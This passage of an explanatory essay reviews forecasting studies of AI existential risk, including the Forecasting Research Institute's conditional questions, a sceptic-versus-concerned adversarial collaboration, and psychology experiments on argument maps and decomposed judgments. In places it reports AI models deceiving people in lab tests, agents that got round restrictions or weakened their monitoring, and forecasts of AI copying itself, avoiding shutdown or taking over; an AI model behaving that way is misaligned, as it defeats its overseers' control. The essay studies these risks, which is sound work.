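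The nine-fold figure doesn't describe a typical question from the interviews either. The team had already screened the 75 questions, partly by asking the same eight superforecasters which ones were informative. As a check, it kept two random questions from the bottom half of the ranking. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular questions. An hour with an expert may therefore produce many ordinary questions, and much of the benefit may come from screening them afterwards.

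That sorting was unreliable. For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' one-minute scores had almost no correlation with their 20-minute scores. All of them initially gave the revenue question zero, but it later came second among the questions for 2030. One of the two randomly picked questions, about AI buying goods by itself, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The 62 questions that the team left out may include better ones than the winners.

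The popular questions were also a weak comparison, because people on forecasting sites choose questions they enjoy or whose answers they care about, and nobody had selected these for how informative they might be about extinction. Two of them, whether AI will generate a full-length film and whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess, scored 0.00% with the superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues find it unsurprising that a deliberate search for informative questions does better, and think that forecasting sites might get equally good ones by rewarding users for them. Comparing against those questions would be a fairer test, and collecting them that way would be much cheaper than conducting 24 interviews. The experts might also have judged the popular questions less harshly than the superforecasters did. They rated only two, but the one about AI matching graduate students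 in an exam came third of the 13 questions they rated.

The best question is also weak because it is so close to the outcome it is meant to predict. A world where AI has killed a million people by accident and governments have failed to respond is already far along in some extinction scenarios. Most people would recognize the danger without a tree, and by then it might be too late to act. The scoring rule gives higher scores to questions this close to the outcome and no credit for early warning. A policymaker might reasonably prefer a question that scores 1% and resolves by 2030 to one that scores 6% and may not resolve until 2050.

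### Whether a warning is bad news

On average, the experts would nearly double their forecasts if AI locked many people out of ordinary life by 2030. A reader of the institute's forum post about the study found this surprising. Such an event is a reason to raise the forecast because it suggests that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting, which would lower the risk.

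Either effect can win. Take an imaginary forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that AI will be hard to control, in which case the risk is 20%, or easy to control, in which case it is 2%. A serious accident has a 30% chance of happening if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy, so an accident would raise the chance that control is hard from 50% to 75%. If no accident happens, the risk is 9.9%. If one happens and leads to reforms that halve the danger, the risk is

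75% × 10% + 25% × 1% = 7.8%

so the accident is good news overall. If the reforms remove only a quarter of the danger, the risk is

75% × 15% + 25% × 1.5% = 11.6%

and the accident is bad news. Two people could agree on everything except how governments respond to accidents, and still change their forecasts in opposite directions.

The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of accident might provoke little reaction or be hard to recover from. It added that worried participants in its other study, many of whom also took part in this one, would lower their forecasts after a series of disasters that killed many people or did great damage. The top question avoids the problem by specifying that the response is inadequate, but this also makes the event it asks about closer to the catastrophe.

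Value of information counts rises and falls in a forecast alike, so it can't reveal such a conflict. A question can score well with two people even if its answer would drive their forecasts further apart. The institute measures this separately with the value of discrimination, which estimates whether an answer would bring two people's forecasts closer together.

### The questions since 2024

The institute posted the extinction question and four of the top indicators to public forecasting sites in August 2024. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also collects forecasts of extinction with and without each of the four events. Few people have answered, and their forecasts differ widely. The lockout question, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, stood at 7.9% in January 2025 with 16 forecasters. Manifold's question of the same name stood at 34%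 with five traders.

In May 2026, the prices in Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* contradicted one another. They put the risk of extinction at 13% if deep learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall risk should lie between those two numbers. The prices for the power-seeking question were 45% and 13%, which imply an overall risk of at least 13%. Both pairs of prices can be right only if the risk is exactly 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling and no developer will ever shut down a power-seeking system. Nobody had corrected the prices because so little money was at stake.

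Manifold was still quoting prices for both answers to these questions in May 2026, and most of the 75 have deadlines in 2030 or later. The question closest to being answered is probably one about deceptive AI, which scored 0.98% with the superforecasters. Its short version describes experts finding, after a costly incident, that a leading laboratory's system had behaved deceptively. But under the full rules, it is enough for a leading laboratory to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of their models deceiving people in tests, so on a plain reading of the rules the answer is already yes.

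The superforecasters had given this event a 32% chance and said it would multiply their forecasts by 3.2 on average. They may have had a costly incident in mind, in which case they would learn much less from a laboratory's report about a test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants for new forecasts once the questions start to resolve in 2030, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. The institute could start sooner with the question about deceptive AI.

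## The adversarial collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the institute's tournament had changed neither side's views much. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more structure. It brought together 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were worried about one, and gave them eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would move them closer together. *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

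### Who took part and what they did

All 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had taken part in the tournament, where they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The team chose people who had explained their forecasts well and seemed easy to work with. For the other group, the team wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers. Choosing participants this way is sensible for studying why two camps disagree, but it can't show how common either view is.

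The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The team defined this as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and fairly prosperous wouldn't count.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. They also argued on an online forum. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the team turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading and three question-and-answer sessions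 with specialists in AI risk, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts.

### Before and after

| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

(The starting medians are the pair that Lohn suggested might reflect equally little evidence of catastrophe.)

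The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than before. GPT-4 had just come out, and they could have learned of this shift from the news without joining the study. Another member went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't immediately die out. That person still expected AI to take control, so the lower forecast doesn't mean they had become more hopeful.

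Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One doubled their forecast because most other people had given higher ones. Another, who had started at 0.000001%, saw about a 50% chance that their forecast would change over the next seven years, almost certainly upward, and so multiplied it by ten. Making a forecast consistent with one's own expectations is a good reason to change it, and doing so required no new facts about AI. The same sceptic later multiplied the forecast by ten again, by their own account with "very little in the way of logic".

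Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the disagreement lasted. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things to happen in the longer run, or disagreed about how to reason about the future, whether or not AI is involved.

### Whether the sides understood each other

After the project, the team asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptical case much as the sceptics did. Both groups listed the sceptical arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics likewise reported that the concerned group pointed to fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on developers to be careless.

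The two groups' accounts didn't match perfectly. The concerned group argued that *survival* would require many things to go right, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account left this out. The sceptics put more weight than the concerned group did on the argument that people should be cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them or the facts.

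Rosenberg and colleagues call all this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems better, because the team never asked participants whether the other side had understood their arguments, and someone can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. But after 80 hours of work, it is hard to argue that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case for concern.

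### Value of discrimination

To test the second explanation, the team needed to know which events by 2030 would bring the two sides' views closer together. It used the *value of discrimination*, which measures how much closer two people should expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question.

Take an invented pair whose forecasts match the final medians. The concerned person gives some event a 40% chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 26% if it happened and 16% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the event a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 0.9% or 0.03%. Their current forecasts are therefore

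- Concerned: 40% × 26% + 60% × 16% = 20%
- Sceptic: 10% × 0.9% + 90% × 0.03% = 0.117%

| | Now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 0.117% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 25.1 | 16.0 |
| Concerned forecast divided by sceptical one | 171 | 29 | 533 |

If the event happens, both people become more worried, but the gap between their forecasts widens by about five points because the concerned person's forecast rises more. If it doesn't happen, the gap narrows by about four points.

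The average depends on how likely the event is, which is one of the things they disagree about. The study's method takes the geometric mean of their odds. The concerned person's odds are 2/3 and the sceptic's are 1/9, so the shared odds are √(2/3 × 1/9) = 0.272, or a probability of 21.4%. The expected gap is then

21.4% × 25.10 + 78.6% × 15.97 = 17.9 points

which is two points narrower than today's.

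All of this narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely the event is. Each person's two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability that person gives the event, average to their current forecast. If both gave the event the same probability, the expected gap in points would therefore equal the current gap, however far the answer would move either of them. The gap should shrink by only 0.3 points on average if the concerned person's 40% is right, and by three points if the sceptic's 10% is right.

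The last row of the table reverses the picture. Measured as a ratio, the gap narrows if the event happens and widens if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues use a measure that takes account of both. For two forecasts p and q, they add the Kullback–Leibler divergence in each direction, which simplifies to

disagreement = (p − q) × log₂(odds of p / odds of q)

For the invented pair, this is 1.538 bits now, 1.324 if the event happens and 1.487 if it doesn't. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the expected one:

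1.538 − (21.4% × 1.324 + 78.6% × 1.487) = 0.086 bits

or 5.6% of the current disagreement. A negative result would mean that the answer should drive the two people further apart.

### The best crux for 2030

The strongest real crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of this question would remove more disagreement than any other question due to be resolved by 2030.

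The table shows the pair with the median result, under the aliases the team gave them.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |

The sceptics and the concerned start 22.7 points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to 30.3 points and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove 5.35% of the disagreement, which they translate into 1.2 points. They seem to have applied the 5.35%, which comes from a logarithmic measure, to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by the probability of each answer, gives a narrowing of 1.0 point. By either method, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

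Even this small convergence is expected to come mainly from concerned people worrying less if evaluators find nothing by 2030. Both groups thought a "yes" unlikely, with medians of 1% for sceptics and 25% for the concerned. Some concerned participants would also find a "yes" partly reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were able to catch the danger.

Other answers would push the groups apart. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. For the median pair, learning the answer to this question should increase disagreement by about 10%.

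More generally, the two sides were waiting for different evidence. The table gives the median value of information of several questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
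| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think that if people whose reasoning participants trust became more or less worried, participants would assume something important had happened, rather than just copy them. The sceptics didn't make the same assumption about alignment researchers.

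These scores depend on unreliable estimates. The team asked twice about a scenario with two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the scenario went from being some of the worst news on the list to being good news. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also not know in advance what will change their minds. Concerned participants said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because politicians had started to pay attention.

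The team considered each crux separately, so it can't say how much several answers together would change anyone's view. Still, the results are evidence against the second explanation. Settling the argument in the next few years would take a much better question than any of these.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation did better. The team also asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, namely extinction, the loss of at least half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

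| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The first three rows add up to 39% for the concerned and 39.6% for the sceptics, which are closer, but separate medians don't have to be consistent. The concerned expect most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

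Part of the agreement comes from counting more kinds of outcome. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high. The gap in percentage points, however, grew from 20 to 27, and fell to ten only over the longer period.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a few important tasks to keep needing people for a long time, and robots to lag behind software. They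 also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

The sharpest disagreement was about what goals AI systems would have. The concerned gave a median 12% chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave about 0.02%. The concerned argued that almost any goal could lead a powerful system to seize resources that people need. The sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely. The dispute went beyond whether a few people in remote places would survive, since the median chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% for the concerned and 1% for the sceptics.

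Thousand-year forecasts have no track record, and an answer of 30% or 40% may partly mean "I don't know". But the survey does show that the sceptics don't think AI is harmless, contrary to a common view of them. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Arguments with many steps

The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted would help much with prediction. Blake suspected that scenarios that look reasonable on paper would have little to do with what actually happens.

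Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this shows. One pointed out that the difference between the two groups is one of worldview only if the concerned also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only on AI, they may be protecting an idea they are attached to. The study covered no other subject, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

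Another commenter thought the difference might follow from the two sides' positions. A sceptic can point out that nobody has ever built superintelligent AI or a technology that kills everyone. Someone who expects this to change has to explain why, which takes several steps whether or not they like long arguments.

A superforecaster who had worked on the earlier tournament accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position can't be defended without one. They added that supporters of an argument should trust it less if careful people with good records spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. Others objected that the team had picked these sceptics because they disagreed, and that the sceptics' records came from geopolitical questions answered within months. Several concerned participants had equally good records. One sceptic answered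 that people chosen for low forecasts could still have raised them by a few points if they had found flaws in their thinking, but they had not raised them.

That is only modest evidence against the case for concern, because many of the concerned also spent dozens of hours on the sceptics' arguments and still gave far higher estimates of the risk than the sceptics did. Later results also give little reason to defer to either side's way of thinking, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts from the tournament were about equally accurate on the questions answered by mid-2025.

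Distrust of long arguments is also a problematic reason for low estimates, because the sceptics' own case was that many separate things must go wrong. One concerned participant observed that sceptics multiply the chances of every step to extinction, while the concerned multiply the chances of everything that survival requires. Soares and Lifland had the same dispute with Carlsmith. A person who distrusts all long chains should distrust both calculations, and is left with simpler comparisons. The superforecaster in the comments found one of these more persuasive than any longer argument: if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents could end up dominant.

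### Locating a disagreement and resolving it

The collaboration did much to show where the two sides disagreed, which only required them to compare their answers. It made clear that the sceptics expected powerful AI this century but doubted that it would soon take control or want to kill anyone. Without it, an outsider might have guessed that they expected AI to stay weak. To resolve the disagreement, at least one side would also need a new fact or argument that it accepted as a reason to change its mind.

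The two groups disagreed sharply about economic growth, but finding out who was right might not settle their disagreement about AI risk. The concerned group's median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought it would show that people could control very capable AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

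Scientists who try this method on their own disputes report something similar. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in such collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most often, both sides understood the problem better afterwards and neither had won. One scholar said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." All 29 came from projects that were published or nearly so, so results may be worse across all such projects. These scholars could also run an experiment to test their rival predictions, which people arguing about what will happen by 2100 can't do.

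### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned did, giving it a 20% chance compared with 10%. Neither group expected to learn much about the risk of catastrophe from the answer. The question's median value of information was zero for the sceptics and 0.29% of the maximum for the concerned.

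The crux about dangerous capabilities would be more informative to both groups, but its current status is hard to judge. AI agents can now work for long periods without help, and developers have reported agents that got round restrictions or weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. Such incidents make a "yes" look more likely than it did in 2023, but the question has four years left and resolves "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities, in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it.

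The question's wording will matter too, because a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong noticed that it allows both an easier and a much harder reading. Meeting the harder standard would be a job for a team of human engineers, since frontier models run on specialised hardware. One sceptic said in advance that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely", with models having the three abilities in a weak form, and that a "yes" would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Based on Yael's and Blake's 2023 forecasts, a "yes" would raise Yael's estimate of the risk by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02.

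## Experiments on argument maps and on judgments made in parts

The adversarial collaboration combined conversation, written debate, cruxes and forecasts, so nobody can say which of these helped. Psychologists have tested similar activities separately, on subjects such as philosophy essays, tobacco harvests and heart attacks. Their experiments show how the form of a question or an argument affects people's answers, though they can't settle who is right about AI.

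### Learning to make argument maps

Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a twelve-week seminar in drawing argument maps. Every week they mapped passages from philosophy papers in groups of two or three. They also spent about five and a half hours mapping more passages on their own, and revised these maps after teachers commented on them. The maps showed reasons in green and objections in red, with a dashed border around any unstated premise.

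In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Cullen, Fan and colleagues gave these students and 56 others logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of term. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations (95% interval 0.37 to 1.04). A standard deviation here measures how much improvement varied from student to student. Some of the difference may come from the seminar students' slightly lower starting scores, because people who do badly on a first test tend to gain more on a second. When Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage fell from about 2.1 questions to 1.5.

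A grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also compared 15 seminar essays with 44 from a lecture course that set the same readings. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher for structure, accuracy and understanding.

These are large effects for one course, but the maps may not have caused all of the improvement. Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. They recruited the comparison group mainly from students who had wanted a place but hadn't got one, which makes the groups more alike. However, those students had no equally intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams. Twelve weeks of hard texts and personal feedback might have helped nearly as much if everyone had written ordinary notes. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) has the same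 problem, because it compares students on an eight-week online course with students who received no instruction.

The measured benefit of mapping also depends on the test used. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder cite before-and-after studies of university students and intelligence analysts as evidence that mapping works in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*. Many such studies used a commercial critical thinking test with poor reliability. When other researchers gave students both that test and LSAT questions, the gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Van der Brugge adds in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018) that even the reliable tests may measure little more than intelligence or careful reading.

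### Reading a finished map

Most people who see an argument map about AI will not have drawn it. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) randomly assigned 131 students to study 30 claims for and against the idea that computers can think, either as ordinary text or as a map already drawn for them. After ten minutes of study, map readers recalled more of the reasons and objections than text readers did. Among students who studied in a lecture hall, map readers scored 8.0 out of 28 on average and text readers scored 5.8, a gap of about half a standard deviation.

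The maps did not improve comprehension. When students judged whether each of 12 claims supported or opposed the main conclusion, map readers got about 6.6 right and text readers about 7.2. The difference was not statistically significant, and guessing would have got six right on average. This is discouraging, because the main purpose of a map is to show which claims support which, although ten minutes may have been too short for anyone to understand the argument.

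A second experiment, with 286 students and a different topic, varied the length of the argument and tested memory again a week later, when 199 of the students came back. The table gives average recall scores out of 24.

| Length | Time of test | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 claims | immediately | 7.76 | 10.83 |
| 30 claims | a week later | 6.28 | 7.58 |
| 50 claims | immediately | 5.26 | 6.47 |
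| 50 claims | a week later | 3.94 | 4.05 |

The maps' advantage was clear at first but no longer statistically significant after a week. Cutting the text from 50 claims to 30 raised immediate recall by 2.5 points, twice as much as turning the long text into a map. A diagram with a hundred nodes might therefore work better for the public if most of them were removed.

The recall test may also have favoured the maps. Each question gave a claim, then "because" or "but", then a blank to fill in, and the maps connected claims with the same kind of labels. In a third experiment, students turned a text into a map, an outline or a summary, and Dwyer and colleagues report that making maps also improved immediate recall.

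Koçak and colleagues hope that maps will help undecided bystanders follow the debate about AI. A bystander who looks at their map of LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments is in the same position as Dwyer's students, without the practice that Cullen's students had. Such a reader might remember more of each side's reasons soon afterwards, but these experiments give little reason to expect them to understand better how the reasons fit together. Neither team tested whether a map helps two people who disagree, which is a different task from helping students learn an argument for a test.

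### Splitting a quantity into parts

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) put five questions to 151 students, including how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Some students guessed the total directly. Others estimated quantities such as the population, the share of people who smoked, how much each smoker used, and how many cigarettes make a pound, and the researchers combined their answers.

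Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an error of 2 means the estimate was double or half the true value. In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, splitting the question gave significantly better answers in nine and worse answers in one. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates made in parts. Splitting helped most on the questions students knew least about, and hardly at all on the number of American families, which most students could guess quite well.

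The researchers gave the students the parts. In a small side experiment, 11 people who chose their own parts did somewhat worse than 11 who used the researchers' version. The difference was not significant, but it is a reason not to assume that people who draw their own trees will benefit as much.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting an estimate into parts can also make it less accurate, a risk that the 1975 results barely showed. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities whole or in parts. The table gives the average error on each of their ten problems, measured in the same way.

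| Quantity | True value | Whole | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
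| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting a question into parts improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers and worsened three of the other four. Very large numbers are hard to judge directly. MacGregor and Armstrong recall that a misprint in the 1975 article turned 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, and other researchers repeated the figure without noticing the error.

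MacGregor and Armstrong exaggerate the gain on the large numbers when they describe it as roughly 20-fold. They subtracted one error from the other, which for car accidents gives 93.3 − 1.9 = 91.4, and took the median of the six differences. Dividing the errors shows how many times more accurate the estimates became. The ratio is about 50 for car accidents, and the median ratio for the six problems is about four.

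Splitting estimates into parts also did not bring people close to the right answer more often. People who estimated whole quantities expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who worked in parts expected 33%, and 9% were. They were slightly less overconfident and made very large errors less often.

### Easier parts and shared errors

MacGregor and Armstrong think splitting an estimate into parts works when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet these conditions. Estimates of each part varied as much as estimates of the total, so people had replaced one hard question with several, and their errors were not independent.

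When parts are multiplied, errors in the same direction compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, the result is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the right answer. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to such errors. Suppose the right probability for each step in a six-step chain like Carlsmith's is 75%, which gives a total of 17.8%. Someone who sets every step a fifth too low, at 60%, gets 4.7%, about a quarter of the right answer. If they instead set three of the steps a fifth too high, at 90%, they get 15.7%, which is nearly right.

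Estimates of AI risk probably contain errors that push several judgments in the same direction. Someone who is wrong about how well institutions cope with new technology will be wrong in the same direction about whether developers heed warnings, whether governments act and whether people regain control. Carlsmith's reviewers showed this pattern, since those who gave one premise a high probability tended to give others high probabilities too.

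It is also doubtful whether the parts of the AI question are easier to judge than the whole. A student who can't guess the size of the tobacco harvest has met smokers and knows roughly how much they smoke. Nobody has comparable experience of what people would do after an AI system had caused a trillion dollars of damage. Splitting may help more with the more familiar parts, such as how fast computing power is growing or how companies respond to competition.

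MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a quantity into parts only if it is both uncertain and extreme, and they count very small probabilities as extreme. AI risk is uncertain, but it may not be extreme. If the true risk is one in a million, people may find it hard to judge as a whole and do better with the parts, but if it is 20% they may not. People disagree about the size of the risk, so they can't use the rule to decide whether to split it.

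Researchers could still use part of the procedure by asking one random group for a headline probability and another for the probability of each step, then comparing how widely the answers vary. If people differ more about the steps than about the whole, the steps are probably not easier to judge. But agreement wouldn't prove that either set of answers was accurate. The quiz experiments could measure accuracy only because their questions had known answers.

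### Naming the parts of an event

In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Other people judged the parts separately and gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attacks and 33% for other natural causes. These three categories cover the same deaths, but their probabilities add up to 73%.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

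P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of A usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten or makes known ones more prominent. Suppose a person gives "AI catastrophe" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, and so puts the risk at 10%. If a list of ways catastrophe could happen doubles its support, the estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If a list of ways to avoid catastrophe instead doubles the support for "no AI catastrophe", the estimate falls to 1/19, or 5%. Either way, the estimate changes even though the person has learned nothing about AI except how someone chose to arrange the possibilities.

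Experts also judge a set of possibilities more likely when more of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 hospital doctors to diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more named diagnoses. They gave an average total of 69% to these three and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The extra names also cut the average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, from 31% to 16%.

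In another of the team's experiments, 52 physicians considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged only one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. When medical students judged only whether the same patient would survive his stay in hospital, one group gave survival a 78% chance and the other gave death 21%, a total of 99%. People therefore neglect alternatives that nobody has named, rather than simply exaggerating whatever they are asked about. When there are only two possibilities, naming one makes the other obvious.

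A scenario tree whose probabilities must add up to 100% can't produce a total of 164%, but it can still move probability towards the branches with the most detail. In *Fault trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams of what can go wrong in a complex system. People hardly noticed when the diagram left something out, and they considered a problem more important if the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. Someone who draws four branches for AI disasters and one called "things go fine" may therefore get a higher risk estimate than someone who draws the reverse. Two-way splits, like those in the tree by Herrington's team, should suffer less from this, because each branch has only one alternative.

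### Detailed stories

Tversky and another psychologist, Daniel Kahneman, described a woman named Linda who had the personality and interests of a political activist. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it.

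One objection is that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of another group still rated the combination as more likely. Training in statistics reduced the error but didn't remove it. When students rated each statement on a scale, 82% of undergraduates made it, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

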